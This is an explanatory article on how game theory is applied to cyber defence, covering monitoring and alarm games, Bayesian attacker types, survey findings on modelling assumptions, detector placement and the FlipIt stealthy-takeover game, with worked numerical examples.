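# Game theory in cybersecurity and the uncertainty it leaves out

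## What a security game is and what it asks the defender to know

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out its modern form in a 1944 book about economic behaviour, and economists have relied on it for decades. Galinkin (2021), in *Information Security Games*, traces its use in computer security to a 1997 paper by Paul Syverson. By the early 2000s researchers were using it to calculate how often a defender should check for intruders, which machines to watch, and how much to spend.

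Defenders cannot watch everything, because each alert an analyst investigates takes time from something else. Attackers choose where to strike with some idea of where the defender is looking. If a defender estimates the chance of an attack from last year's incidents and moves the sensors accordingly, the move changes that chance. Game theory deals with this by treating the attacker as someone who responds to the defense.

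A game is a model that lists the players, the actions open to each, and each player's numerical payoff from every combination of actions. In *Game Theory Meets Network Security and Privacy*, Manshaei, Zhu and colleagues (2013) define a payoff as the benefit of an outcome minus its cost. A security game is a game between attackers and defenders.

### One defender, one attacker

*Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity*, a review of the field by Collins, Xu and Brown (2024) at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, gives the smallest useful example of a security game. A defender decides whether to monitor a system, and an attacker decides whether to attack it. Each cell of the payoff table lists the defender's payoff first.

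| | Attack | Hold off |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| Do not monitor | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |

The defender loses 1 by monitoring, which stops any attack. If the attacker attacks an unmonitored system, the defender loses 5 and the attacker gains 5. If the attacker attacks a monitored system, the attacker loses 1.

No pair of fixed actions is stable here. If the defender never monitors, the attacker attacks, so the defender wants to monitor. The attacker then holds off, so the defender would rather save the cost of monitoring, and the cycle repeats. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. This game has one only in mixed strategies, which are plans to choose among actions at random with stated probabilities. The mathematician John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if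 players can use mixed strategies.

To find the equilibrium, let *p* be the probability that the defender monitors. An attack gives the attacker −1 if the defender is monitoring and 5 if not, an average of 5 − 6*p*, while not attacking gives 0. The two are equal when *p* is 5/6. The attacker would always attack if *p* were lower and never attack if it were higher. Let *q* be the probability that the attacker attacks. It must make the defender indifferent between monitoring and not monitoring. The defender loses 1 by monitoring, whether or not there is an attack, and an average of 5*q* by not monitoring, so the two are equal when *q* is 1/5. At the equilibrium, the defender monitors five times in six, the attacker attacks one time in five, and the defender loses 1 on average.

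The defender's equilibrium monitoring rate of 5/6 depends only on the attacker's payoffs. If the attacker gains *g* from a success and loses *c* from a failure, the rate is *g*/(*g* + *c*). If the defender lost 50 from a breach instead of 5, the monitoring rate would stay at 5/6, but the attacker would attack one time in fifty. Collins and colleagues call this the most counterintuitive aspect of the calculation. It is awkward for security because the attacker's payoffs are the numbers a defender is least likely to have.

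A wrong guess about the attacker's gain can lead to large losses. If the defender believes that a successful attack is worth only 1 to the attacker, it monitors half the time. If success is actually worth 5, the attacker earns 2 on average from attacking, so it attacks every round and the defender loses an average of 3 a round. If the defender instead guesses 10, it monitors ten rounds in eleven, the attacker stays away, and the defender loses only the cost of monitoring, about 0.91 a round. Overestimating the attacker's gain is much safer than underestimating it in this game because monitoring costs little compared with a breach and catches every attack. If monitoring were costly or missed some attacks, underestimating could easily be safer.

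### Committing first, and not knowing who comes second

In the equilibrium above, neither side sees the other's plan. Real attackers often scout a network before they strike, so many researchers prefer a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a strategy first and the attacker sees it and responds. The attacker knows the probability of each defensive action but not which one was drawn that day. In the monitoring game, a defender who visibly commits to monitoring at a rate just above 5/6 deters the attacker completely and has an expected loss of about 0.83, compared with 1 at the Nash equilibrium. Collins and colleagues compare the assumption that the attacker knows the defender's strategy to Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

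The standard method for solving such a game considers the attacker's possible responses one at a time. For each response, it finds the defender's best mix among those that would make that response the attacker's best choice. It then keeps the mix that is best for the defender overall. The search for each response is a linear program, a kind of optimisation that computers handle well. But checking which response is best for the attacker requires the attacker's payoffs, so a defender who commits first still has to know them.

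A Bayesian game relaxes that demand. Players have private types, which are hidden facts about themselves, and the other players assign probabilities to those types. Suppose the attacker is either a vandal, who gains 1 from a success, or a thief, who gains 5, and that each loses 1 from a failure. The vandal gives up once the defender monitors half the time, the thief only at 5/6. A defender who commits to 5/6 deters both and loses 0.83 to monitoring. A defender who commits to 1/2 deters the vandal and loses 0.5, but loses 3 against a thief. Committing to 1/2 is better only if the probability of a thief is below 2/15, or about 13 per cent. The defender therefore needs a probability for each type of attacker, but doesn't need to know which one is out there.

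The usual solution here is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, in which every type of every player does the best it can given the probabilities. When the game has several rounds, players also revise those probabilities by Bayes' rule as they watch each other act.

The security literature also uses four other families of games. In a stochastic game, the situation, such as which machines the attacker has taken over, changes partly at random and partly through the players' actions. In a differential game, time and the state of the system vary continuously. Evolutionary games model populations whose mix of strategies shifts over time, and analysts look for a mix that persists when a small group deviates from it. Coalitional games model which groups form and hold together, for instance among firms that share warnings about attacks.

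Galinkin distinguishes incomplete information, where a player does not know the others' payoffs or available strategies, from imperfect information, where a player does not know the current state of play. Poker players have complete but imperfect information, because they know what everyone wants but cannot see each other's cards. A defender has imperfect information when they do not know which machines are infected, and incomplete information when they do not know what the intruder wants. Most defenders have both problems. Galinkin found that researchers disagreed about whether to model incomplete information, though the trend by 2021 was towards doing so.

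### Prediction and prescription

Economists mostly use an equilibrium to predict. They do not suppose that anybody in a market has solved the game. Each player tries something, looks at the payoff and adjusts, and if the process settles, it settles at an equilibrium. For this a player needs to know only how well things are going for themselves. (It need not settle. In the monitoring game, players who always answer the other side's last move go round the circle for ever.)

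Predictive models also give mixed strategies a more natural meaning. Arce (2026), in *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities*, models two competing software ecosystems, the users who choose between them and the hackers who attack them. If the hackers' mixed strategy puts 0.3 on the first ecosystem, then 30 per cent of hackers target it, and no individual hacker chooses at random. This interpretation goes back to Nash's dissertation, and it lets the mixture represent differences between hackers that the model leaves out. It fits a single company's monitoring less well, and there Arce reads the probability as how intensively the company defends.

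Arce also avoids solving for the equilibrium and works out only the direction in which each side's incentives move. If attacking an ecosystem becomes cheaper, for example, hackers have more incentive to target it. The same approach works in the monitoring game. The rate *g*/(*g* + *c*) goes up whenever *g* does, so a defender who knows only that stolen data now fetches a higher price knows to monitor more, but not how much more. This is a modest use of game theory, and the defender needs to know much less to apply it.

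Most work on cyber defence uses game theory prescriptively, meaning that the defender computes an equilibrium in order to carry it out. Manshaei and colleagues mention in a single sentence that game theory can guide decisions and predict attackers, and Collins and colleagues build much of their argument on the difference between these uses. A player who drifts into an equilibrium needs to know only their own payoffs, while a player who computes one needs, for most kinds of equilibrium, to know the whole game. In the monitoring example, the defender would need to know the attacker's gain and the attacker's loss from failure, and be right that there is one attacker whose only options are to attack or hold off. Defenders can measure their own side at least roughly, including the staff time a false alarm takes up and the repairs and lost business a breach would cause, but they have no comparable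 way to measure the attacker's side.

In principle, the defender could adjust by trial and error, as players in some economic models do, but on a live network some of the errors would be breaches. Researchers who take this approach usually let software learn in a simulated network instead, but the simulator has to assume the facts that the defender lacks.

### What eighty papers took for granted

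The best count of how much published models assume is still the one by Collins and colleagues. They ran six searches on Google Scholar, such as "moving target defense game" and "stealthy game", and looked at the top 20 results each time. They ran each search twice, once limited to 2017 to 2022 and once with no date limit, taking only the five most cited qualifying papers from the undated search. A paper qualified if it appeared in a reasonably well-cited English-language venue, addressed a cybersecurity problem, built a game and interpreted the solution in security terms. This produced 147 papers, and removing duplicates and papers outside the scope left 80.

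The papers fall into four areas of application:

- tuning an intrusion detection system, which is software that scans activity on a computer or network and raises alerts (15 papers)
- defending against an advanced persistent threat, a skilled, well-resourced attacker who enters a chosen target by stages and stays hidden (26)
- moving target defence, in which the defender repeatedly changes a system's configuration so that an attacker's knowledge goes stale (28, including work on honeypots, which are fake machines set up to attract and expose attackers)
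- the sharing of threat information between organisations (12)

These add up to 81, so presumably one paper counts twice.

To sort out what each model assumes, the review separates three levels.

| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Current moment | The action under way, the state of the system, the history so far | Which machines the attacker holds today |
| Game instance | The players, their actions and their payoffs | One attacker with three known exploits, each with a stated cost |
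| Game space | Every set of players, actions and payoffs that might be the true one | One attacker or two, with or without a fourth exploit |

Nearly all the models stop at the second level. In these models, the defender may be unsure of the current state, such as which machines are infected, but knows which game is being played. According to the review's summary, every type of model requires the defender to know the players and the available actions, and every type except the Bayesian also requires the defender to know the opponents' payoffs.

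The field is also rather uniform. Five types of model make up 74 per cent of the total: simultaneous games with a payoff table like the one above, Bayesian games, differential games, stochastic games, and FlipIt, in which two sides keep seizing a resource without seeing who holds it. The 74 per cent may be a little low, because the review's own table of model types puts 64 of 79 papers (81 per cent) in those five groups. Nash equilibrium and its close relatives (Bayes–Nash and Stackelberg) account for 79 per cent of the solutions, and 76 per cent of the models have only two players.

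Collins and colleagues then list twelve things that a complete statement of a player's knowledge would cover, from the set of players to the timing of moves, and report that no paper in the literature states them all. This is partly because three of the twelve are "game space" entries that the review itself introduces, which earlier writers could hardly have declared. Their more important criticism is that papers traditionally define a game by its players, actions and payoffs and leave readers to work out the rest from the text, so a security engineer needs expertise in game theory to find out what data the model requires.

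The count also stops in 2022, favours papers that search engines rank highly, leaves out privacy, and does not cover whether any model fits real measurements. The review circulated in January 2024 as *SoK*, short for "systematisation of knowledge", and took its present title in a February 2025 revision. It seems never to have been published in a journal, since Arce still cited it as a preprint in May 2026.

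Other surveys mostly agree with it rather than extend it. Galinkin had already found that almost all the games had one attacker and one defender, that authors tended to stop once they had an equilibrium, and that hardly anyone tested a model against real or simulated attackers. *A review of attacker-defender games*, which covers 127 journal articles from fifteen years and is not confined to computers, likewise reports that the common assumptions are hard to relax. *Game Theory in Cybersecurity* (Egan, Gautam and Ben-Idris, 2025) introduces the subject to readers who know one of the two fields and want to learn the other, rather than auditing assumptions. Individual papers continue to make gradual progress on the problem. In June 2026 Queen Mary University of London announced one by Pasquale Malacaria and Yunxiao Zhang that extends Stackelberg security games to a defender who is unsure, at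 each turn, what state the attacker is in.

### Three things the defender may not know

The review's main recommendation is that models represent three kinds of uncertainty about the adversary. The monitoring game shows how each kind can make a model's advice to the defender wrong.

Payoff uncertainty means not knowing what an attacker gains from an attack or spends on it. For example, a defender may not know whether the attacker is a vandal or a thief, or may estimate a payoff as 1 when its true value is 5.

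Action-set uncertainty means not knowing what an attacker can do. If the attacker has an exploit that monitoring does not catch, the attacker will use it every time, the defender will lose 5 every time, and monitoring will be wasted. A defender who follows the original recommendation and monitors at 5/6 then loses about 5.83 a round, compared with 5 for never monitoring. The review's example is an attacker with a list of vulnerabilities that the defender has not seen. Collins and colleagues suggest writing down several possible lists and letting the defender learn which one is real from the attacker's actions.

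Player-set uncertainty means not knowing how many attackers there are or who they are. The defender usually sees network addresses, and a single attacker can control many of those. Suppose each attacker has a one-in-ten chance of being a thief and is otherwise a vandal. Against one attacker, monitoring half the time gives the defender an expected loss of 0.75, which is better than the 0.83 from monitoring 5/6 of the time to deter everybody. Against two such attackers, the expected damage under half-time monitoring doubles and the loss rises to 1.00, while the loss from deterrence stays the same, so the defender should switch to 5/6. Attackers may also work together. A Nash equilibrium guarantees only that no player can gain by deviating alone, so two attackers may still gain by deviating jointly.

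The review represents each uncertainty as a set of possibilities. A defender who might face one, two or three attackers would write down three player sets, with the true one still to be discovered. Doing the same for actions and payoffs gives the full game space.

### Harsanyi's reduction and its price

Game theorists studied this problem long before it arose in network defense. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players, I–III*, considered players who are unsure about one another's payoffs, the available strategies, or what the others know, which covers much of the review's list. His method is the Bayesian game described above. Ohio State University's lecture notes, *Bayesian Games*, explain that Harsanyi added an extra player called nature, who moves first and picks the hidden facts. Players who don't know which game they are in can then be treated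 as players who haven't seen nature's move, and they can handle that uncertainty as they handle hidden cards in poker.

Harsanyi also argued that uncertainty about actions can be rewritten as uncertainty about payoffs, so it needs no separate treatment. An action that a player lacks affects the game in the same way as an action that the player has but would never choose. To model an attacker who may or may not have the undetectable exploit, the modeller gives the exploit to every attacker and adds a type whose payoff from using it is so low that it never does. That type behaves exactly like an attacker without the exploit.

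The review describes Bayesian games in its main text as usually representing uncertainty about payoffs, but in a note to a table as most commonly representing uncertainty about action sets. Harsanyi's argument explains the difference, since it implies that the same model can represent either.

The same trick largely works for uncertainty about the number of players. If there may be one attacker or two, the modeller always includes two and gives the second a possible type for whom any attack would be ruinous. That type never attacks, so it has the same effect as an absent player, provided that holding off doesn't change anyone else's payoffs. The case of one attacker behind two addresses takes more care. Because one person can coordinate the two addresses, while two people with one each may not, the list of possibilities has to include both arrangements, with different actions in each. The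 trick also requires a maximum number of attackers. Where there is no sensible maximum, game theorists can use other models in which the number of players and their types are random.

So the game space adds little to what Bayesian games could already express. I think its value is more practical, because a modeller who has to write out the possible player sets will notice if they have written only one.

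The review's sets also lack the probabilities that a Bayesian game has. Collins and colleagues want the defender to learn through interaction which possibility is real, but learning by Bayes' rule has to start from a prior, a set of probabilities held before any evidence comes in. In the example of the vandal and the thief, the defender's best choice depended on whether the chance of a thief was above or below 13 per cent, and a list of types doesn't include that chance. Some game theorists work without priors. They start with only the list of possible games and work out which outcomes remain reasonable whatever the players believe. This usually gives a range of outcomes, so a defender who has to set a monitoring rate still needs a rule for choosing within it, such as preparing for the worst case on the list.

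In its standard form, Harsanyi's framework assumes a common prior, meaning that all players start from the same probabilities over types and know that they do. Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by `Bayesian' Players, Part III*, calls games consistent when a common prior exists and inconsistent when it does not. A ransomware gang and a hospital's security team have no obvious reason to share one. This matters less when the defender commits first and the attacker sees the plan, because the attacker then has no need to guess what the defender believes, and only the defender's own probabilities affect the result. When both move at once, the attacker's best choice depends on what the attacker thinks the defender expects, so wrongly assuming common beliefs can distort the whole solution.

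The list of types also has to be complete. Suppose the defender allows for vandals and thieves, commits to a rate just above 5/6, and meets a third kind of attacker, who values a success at 20. This attacker earns about 2.5 from each attempt and never stops, and the defender loses about 1.67 a round. The continuing attacks are evidence that something is wrong, but Bayes' rule can only move probability between the vandal and the thief, because a type that starts at zero stays at zero. Statisticians call such a model misspecified because it gives the true situation no probability, so no amount of data can lead to it. A defender can reserve some probability for "something else", which at least lets the defender recognize that something unexpected is happening. But to compute a monitoring rate against this unknown attacker, the defender would have to specify what it can do and what it wants.

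## When to raise an alarm: the intrusion detection game

The monitoring game began as a model of detection software. Collins and colleagues took its payoffs from *A Game Theoretic Approach to Decision and Analysis in Network Intrusion Detection* (Alpcan and Başar, 2003), which treats the intrusion detection system itself as a player. Alpcan and Başar proposed two ways to use the reports that the system receives from sensors across a network. One is a warning display that quickly shows administrators the network's condition. The other is a "security attack game" between the system and an attacker, and they found exact formulas for the Nash equilibrium in some parts of it.

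In their later book, *Network Security*, Alpcan and Başar present their models "merely as first steps" and concede that none of their techniques comes close to a good expert's judgement. But experts are few and slow, and a packet filter has to make a decision in milliseconds and repeat it millions of times, so software is a natural candidate for a player. Whoever sets the filter's threshold is choosing how many false alarms to accept for each missed attack, and a game is a way to make that choice deliberately.

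The alarm game has the same payoffs and equilibrium as the monitoring game, with raising an alarm in place of monitoring. In equilibrium, the system raises an alarm 5/6 of the time and the attacker attacks 1/5 of the time. The attacker's payoffs alone determine the alarm rate.

### A guarantee that needs no guess about the attacker

The system loses 1 on average at this equilibrium. It would also lose 1 by always raising an alarm, because its payoff from an alarm is −1 whether or not there is an attack. Game theorists call this the maximin strategy, the one with the best worst-case payoff. Finding it requires only the system's own payoffs.

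The equilibrium mix is riskier than constant alarms. An attacker who faces an alarm rate of 5/6 earns zero on average whether it attacks or not, so it has no reason to keep to one attack in five. The system loses an average of about 1.67 a round if the attacker always attacks and 0.83 if it never does. The defender takes on this risk, yet its average loss at equilibrium is no lower than with constant alarms. This depends on the payoffs, though. If responding to a real attack took more work and meant a loss of 2, constant alarms would only guarantee a loss of no more than 2, while the equilibrium loss would average 1.25.

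With the original payoffs, randomising helps the defender only if the defender commits openly to a rate and the attacker stays away. The table compares several of these commitments, with the attacker's gain expressed as a multiple of its loss from a failed attack.

| Alarm rate | Deters attackers whose gain is below | Defender's loss if deterred | Defender's loss if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
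| 5/6 | 5 | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| 9/10 | 9 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| 19/20 | 19 | 0.95 | 1.20 |
| Always | any | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Compared with constant alarms, an alarm rate of *p* reduces the defender's loss by 1 − *p* if it deters the attacker and increases it by 4(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. Any rate below 1 is therefore worthwhile only if the defender is more than 80 per cent sure that it will deter the attacker. If a breach caused a loss of 50 instead of 5, the defender would have to be more than 98 per cent sure.

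The assumption that an attacker loses a fifth as much from failure as it gains from success also favours the defender. A remote attacker who fails has often lost only a little time. If the loss from failure were 0.05, the defender would need an alarm rate above 99 per cent to deter attacks, and would save almost nothing compared with constant alarms.

An analyst who gets an alarm for every event is no better off than one without a detection system, but the game's payoffs don't reflect this. Arce explains random monitoring as a way to save the staff time, computing and energy that constant monitoring would use, while unpredictability makes up for the reduced coverage. In the alarm game, the defender loses only a fifth more with full coverage than with the lowest alarm rate that deters attacks. A team that can investigate only 50 of 5,000 alerts a day can't cover enough of them to guarantee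 deterrence.

A defender can also decide without using the attacker's payoffs, by estimating the probability of an attack from past records and choosing the cheapest response. In this game, that means raising an alarm whenever the probability exceeds 1/5. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared this approach, which they call decision theory, with game theory. They found that firms usually pay less with game theory, because decision theory often makes the detection system too strict or too lax. But when the two approaches lead to similar settings, decision theory costs the same or less. They acknowledge that the payoffs game theory needs are hard to estimate, and that an attack probability is easier to estimate.

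### Sensors that make mistakes

In the game so far, an alarm has caught every attack. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Intrusion Detection in Access Control Systems* (Alpcan and Başar, 2004) adds an unreliable sensor. In the paper's example, which Hammar (2021) works through in seminar slides, the sensor gives an alert in two-thirds of attacks and one-third of quiet periods. The defender sees only whether there is an alert, and then decides whether to act.

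When the defender stops an attack, the defender gains 5 and the attacker loses 5. When an attack meets no defence, the defender loses 15 and the attacker gains 10. If the defender responds when there is no attack, the defender loses 10 after a false alert and 5 if the sensor was silent. The attacker gains 5 when the defender responds to a false alert.

At the equilibrium, the attacker attacks one time in five, and the defender acts on six alerts in seven and never acts without one. In fifteen rounds there are on average three attacks, which produce two alerts, and twelve rounds without an attack, which produce four. Two alerts in three are therefore false, but the defender still acts on most alerts because a missed attack does so much damage.

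The defender loses an average of 3 a round at this equilibrium. By acting on 90 per cent of alerts instead of six in seven (86 per cent), it can guarantee a loss of exactly 3 whatever the attacker does. That rate depends only on the defender's payoffs and the sensor's error rates, which the defender can measure. A defender who knew the attacker's payoffs and publicly committed to a rate just above six in seven would lose about 2.86, so knowing them would reduce the loss by about 5 per cent.

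Hammar asks whether the payoffs are realistic, since the equilibrium depends heavily on them, and whether mixed equilibria make sense in practice. Alpcan and Başar's second model avoids the second issue by letting each side choose how much to attack or defend, rather than just whether to. It has a single equilibrium, in which neither side randomises. But the formula for that equilibrium includes the attacker's gain and cost for every kind of attack, so the defender has more values to guess.

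### Where to put the detectors

No budget is large enough to watch every place in a large network, so another group of models deals with which places to watch. *Detecting Network Intrusion via Sampling*, a 2003 Bell Labs paper, models an operator who divides a limited budget for inspecting packets, the small units in which networks carry data, among the network's links. The intruder picks the path on which detection is least likely or, where routers fix the paths, the point of entry. Schmidt, Alpcan and colleagues (2007), in *A Malware Detector Placement Game for Intrusion Detection*, derived strategies for placing detectors and tested them in a simulated network, with both fixed and moving detectors.

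*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed recent version of the game. Its network represents a physical site, with corridors and checkpoints in place of data links. The defender puts at most one sensor on each link, and an attacker's chance of getting through a route is the product of the chances of slipping past each sensor on it. For example, a route with two sensors that each catch half of intruders lets a quarter through.

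The defender has limited money and computing capacity, and must also keep the chance of a false alarm from any sensor below a set limit. That limit quickly becomes harder to meet as sensors are added. If ten independent sensors each give a false alarm 1 per cent of the time, at least one will do so almost 10 per cent of the time.

Lin and colleagues use a small example to show that there may be no stable sensor placement. Two separate routes lead to two targets, and the defender has one perfect sensor. If an attack succeeds, the attacker gains 3 and the defender loses 1. If it is caught, the attacker loses 1 and the defender gains 1. The attacker may use both routes. If the sensor is on the first route, the attacker takes the second, so the defender wants to move the sensor there. The attacker then switches to the first route, and the cycle repeats.

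Randomising solves this, and the solution barely depends on the attacker's payoffs. If the sensor spends half its time on each route, attacking either one gives the attacker an average payoff of 3/2 − 1/2 = 1, so it attacks both. The defender averages zero and can't do better by moving the sensor. The same holds for any gain above 1, because one sensor can't cover both routes often enough to deter an attack. When the budget is too small for deterrence and the targets are alike, the defender can ignore the attacker's exact gain. If the targets differ in value, the attacker's ranking of them matters again.

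The number of possible placements grows very quickly with the size of the network, and Lin and colleagues prove that finding the best one is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. In cases small enough to solve completely, their approximate method for fixed placements came within 3.64 per cent of the exact answer on average. For randomised placements, the average difference was under half a per cent. These figures measure how well the method solves the game when every payoff is given.

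*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) varies what the attacker knows about the defences. The defender chooses which points to protect on an attack graph, a map of how one vulnerability leads to another on the way to a target. The paper assumes a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, so it doesn't need to estimate the attacker's payoffs separately. That assumption doesn't fit a ransomware gang that collects only a fraction of the damage it causes.

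### Arbitrary numbers in a fixed table

Collins and colleagues grant that a defender with full information can use the alarm models to decide how aggressively to flag activity. They mainly object that the numbers have no units and no source. The table makes a false alarm 20 per cent as bad as a breach, and they find no particular justification for that figure. A company could at least correct it from its own records.

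They also object that the table never changes and that nobody has worked out when or how to recalculate it. This matters most for a defender who follows the theory closely. An alarm rate of 84 per cent deters an attacker who gains 5 but fails once the gain passes 5.25. A 6 per cent rise in the price of stolen data would then raise the defender's loss from 0.84 to 1.64 a round. A rate of 90 per cent adds 0.06 a round to the defender's loss but works until the gain reaches 9, so a defender who can't recalculate often should keep a margin.

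Their complaint that these models ignore the state of the network applies more to the alarm table than to the placement models. An earlier paper, *A Survey on Game-Theoretic Approaches for Intrusion Detection and Response Optimization* (Kiennert, Ismail and colleagues, 2018), also criticises the models' assumptions and how researchers validate them.

### One attacker or three behind the same alerts

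Collins and colleagues single out the assumption of one attacker as significant, because a detection system may face many. Their proposed player sets include {1,2}, {1,2,3} and {1,2,3,4}, where player 1 is the defender and the others are attackers.

The defender can use such a list once it has probabilities for the entries. In the earlier case, one attacker in ten is a thief and the rest are vandals. Raising the alarm half the time gives an average loss of 0.5, plus 0.25 for each attacker present. Raising it just over 5/6 of the time gives an average loss of about 0.83, however many attackers there are. The lower rate is better as long as the expected number of attackers is below 4/3. If the defender puts 80 per cent on one attacker, 15 on two and 5 on three, the expected number is 1.25 and the lower rate is better. With 70, 20 and 10 per cent, the expected number is 1.4 and the higher rate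 is better.

The defender therefore needs only a rough count of the attackers for this decision. Undercounting is also worse than overcounting. A defender who mistakes one attacker with three addresses for three attackers loses an extra 0.08 a round, while one who mistakes three attackers for one loses an extra 0.42.

Two addresses may belong to the same attacker if they use the same malware or control servers, or are active at the same hours. Stronger evidence is one address using information that only the other had obtained. Suppose a defender thinks one attacker and two are equally likely, and then sees one address log in with a password that only the other had stolen. If that would happen half the time with one attacker and 1 per cent of the time with two unconnected attackers, the odds become 50 to 1 in favour of one attacker. The defender can also block one address and see whether the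 other continues its unfinished work.

This evidence shows that two addresses share information, but they may not share an owner. Some criminals break into networks and sell the access, so a stolen password may pass between strangers. The list therefore needs an entry for separate attackers who trade information. The attackers' separate gains matter more than whether they know each other when the defender chooses an alarm rate, but the link between them matters more for predicting the next move.

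Researchers have already modelled the simplest case, in which there may be no attacker at all. Manshaei and colleagues describe a Bayesian game by Liu, Comanciu and Man (2006) for wireless networks, where a neighbouring device is either malicious or ordinary. Take an asset worth 5, costs of 1 for attacking and for monitoring, a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent. From their payoff table, the defender should start monitoring once the probability of malice passes about 16 per cent. (The threshold formula printed in the survey always comes out above 1, which would rule out monitoring altogether.)

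Past that point the defender monitors 89 per cent of the time, however suspicious it becomes. Greater suspicion instead makes a malicious device attack less often. The 89 per cent again comes from the attacker's payoffs, which Liu and colleagues set by making the attacker's gain equal to the defender's loss.

Other models deal with what kind of intruder is present. In *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game* (2012), the defender's equilibrium strategy always maximises a single score, "defendability", and the attacker's strategy then follows from it. Manshaei and colleagues describe a game by Zhu and others that allows any number of defending machines and attackers, but every player knows both numbers.

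Newer work mostly goes back to one attacker. *CyGym* (2025), a game built on a network simulator, hides from the defender which devices are compromised but has only two players. Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, study how a defender's beliefs about the attacker's knowledge affect what defensive software learns. They assume a single attacker "without loss of generality", but some generality is lost in the head-count example, where the best alarm rate changes with the number of attackers.

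### Finding out what the attacker gains

According to the review, no intrusion detection model up to 2022 tried to learn the attacker's payoffs or tested how much harm a wrong estimate would do. Collins and colleagues suggest estimating the payoffs from real or simulated data, then checking how robust the equilibrium is to errors in the estimates. In 2026, Lin and colleagues still treated every payoff as known.

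The alarm game suggests one way to estimate an attacker's payoffs. An attacker stops when the alarm rate passes *g*/(*g* + *c*), where *g* is its gain and *c* its loss from failure, so the alarm rate at which attacks stop gives the ratio of gain to loss. If attacks continue at 70 per cent and stop at 80, the gain is between 2.3 and 4 times the loss. The defender has to let some attacks through to learn this, and it needs another way to detect the attacks that no alarm caught. A patient attacker could also stop early to make the defender underestimate its gain and set the alarm rate too low.

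Related work has loosened the requirement in other ways. Manshaei and colleagues report that Buchegger and Alpcan (2008), studying vehicle networks, solved one game with deliberately imprecise payoffs and another in which players knew only their own payoffs and responded to the opponent's past behaviour. The first game gave roughly the same strategies as the version with exact payoffs, which is mildly encouraging. In the second, players randomised more. Zhu and Başar (2009) let a detection system learn its settings by trial and error without knowing how attacks change the state of the network, though their game is zero-sum. Research on physical security has gone further, using Stackelberg methods that optimise against a range of attacker payoffs.

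Ferragut, Brady and colleagues (2016) argue in *HackAttack* that the payoffs in earlier games are very hard to validate, so they drop them and score only who controls the most computers after twenty rounds. Two attackers compete for ten machines. Neither knows which exploits the other has, and each sees only the opponent's moves that it detects. One strategy averages over the moves the opponent might make, and another plans as if the opponent will do nothing. When uncertainty was extreme, the second strategy often did better.

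That result is surprising for a game-theoretic study, but computing time partly explains it. A program that ignores the opponent's possible moves can plan its own further ahead in the same time. The game also has no dedicated defender, so it doesn't show how a detection system should behave when it knows equally little.

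## Hidden takeovers: the FlipIt game

In the detection games, the defender at least has a cue to act, such as an arriving packet or a sensor alarm. A skilled intruder tries to give no such cue, and may control a server for months while its owner believes it is clean. In 2011 the security firm RSA found intruders of this kind in its network. They reportedly wanted military secrets or intellectual property from organisations that used RSA's login tokens, small devices that generate one-time codes.

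Soon afterwards, *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) described a game in which an attacker repeatedly takes complete control of a system, including its secret keys, without the owner noticing. Three of the four researchers worked at RSA's laboratory. The fourth was Ronald Rivest of MIT, whose surname gives RSA its R. He first presented the game in a lecture in 2011.

Van Dijk and colleagues explain the rules by giving each player a button and a light. Pressing the button takes control of a resource, such as a password, a server or a whole network, and always has a cost. The light flashes if the press changed the owner. If it stays dark, the player already had control and wasted the press. Neither player sees the other's button, so pressing is the only way to find out who held the resource. A player's payoff is the share of time in control minus the average cost of pressing per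 unit of time.

A defender might press the button by reinstalling a server or resetting a password, while an attacker presses it by breaking in. The cost of either move is easiest to understand as time in control. If a break-in has a cost of two days, it is worthwhile for the attacker only when it brings more than two days of control on average.

FlipIt therefore leaves out a different kind of knowledge from the alarm game. The players know who is playing, what each can do and what each move costs, but the defender doesn't know the state of its own system.

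### How often to clean a server

Suppose each player moves at regular intervals, starting at a random time. Without the random start, an opponent who knew the schedule could move just after each of the player's moves and keep control almost permanently. The defender moves at rate α0 with cost k0 per move, and the attacker moves at rate α1 with cost k1 per move.

If the attacker moves less often than the defender, at most one break-in falls between two cleanings. The chance that one does is α1/α0. It is equally likely to come at any point in the gap, so the attacker holds the server for half the gap on average. The attacker therefore controls the server for a share α1/(2α0) of the time, and the payoffs are

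- defender: 1 − α1/(2α0) − k0·α0
- attacker: α1/(2α0) − k1·α1

The attacker's payoff is α1 multiplied by (1/(2α0) − k1). If the defender moves faster than 1/(2k1), the bracket is negative and the attacker does best to give up. If the defender moves more slowly, each break-in is profitable and the attacker speeds up until it moves faster than the defender. An equilibrium in which the attacker moves more slowly than the defender is possible only where the bracket is zero, at α0 = 1/(2k1).

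The attacker's rate must then leave the defender no reason to change that choice. For each unit increase in cleaning rate, the defender gains α1/(2α0²) in control at a cost of k0. Setting the two equal gives α1 = 2k0·α0² = k0/(2k1²). This is the equilibrium whenever the defender's cost is lower than the attacker's.

With k0 = 1 and k1 = 2, measured in days, the defender cleans every four days and the attacker breaks in every eight. The defender holds the server 75 per cent of the time, and subtracting 0.25 for cleaning gives it a payoff of 0.5. The attacker's payoff is zero, and it would still be zero if the attacker gave up or broke in every four days. Giving up would raise the defender's payoff to 0.75, and breaking in every four days would lower it to 0.25. As in the alarm game, the attacker has no particular reason to keep to its equilibrium strategy.

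A defender who can announce its rate avoids this problem. If it cleans slightly more often than every four days, the attacker does strictly better by giving up, and the defender's payoff is just under 0.75.

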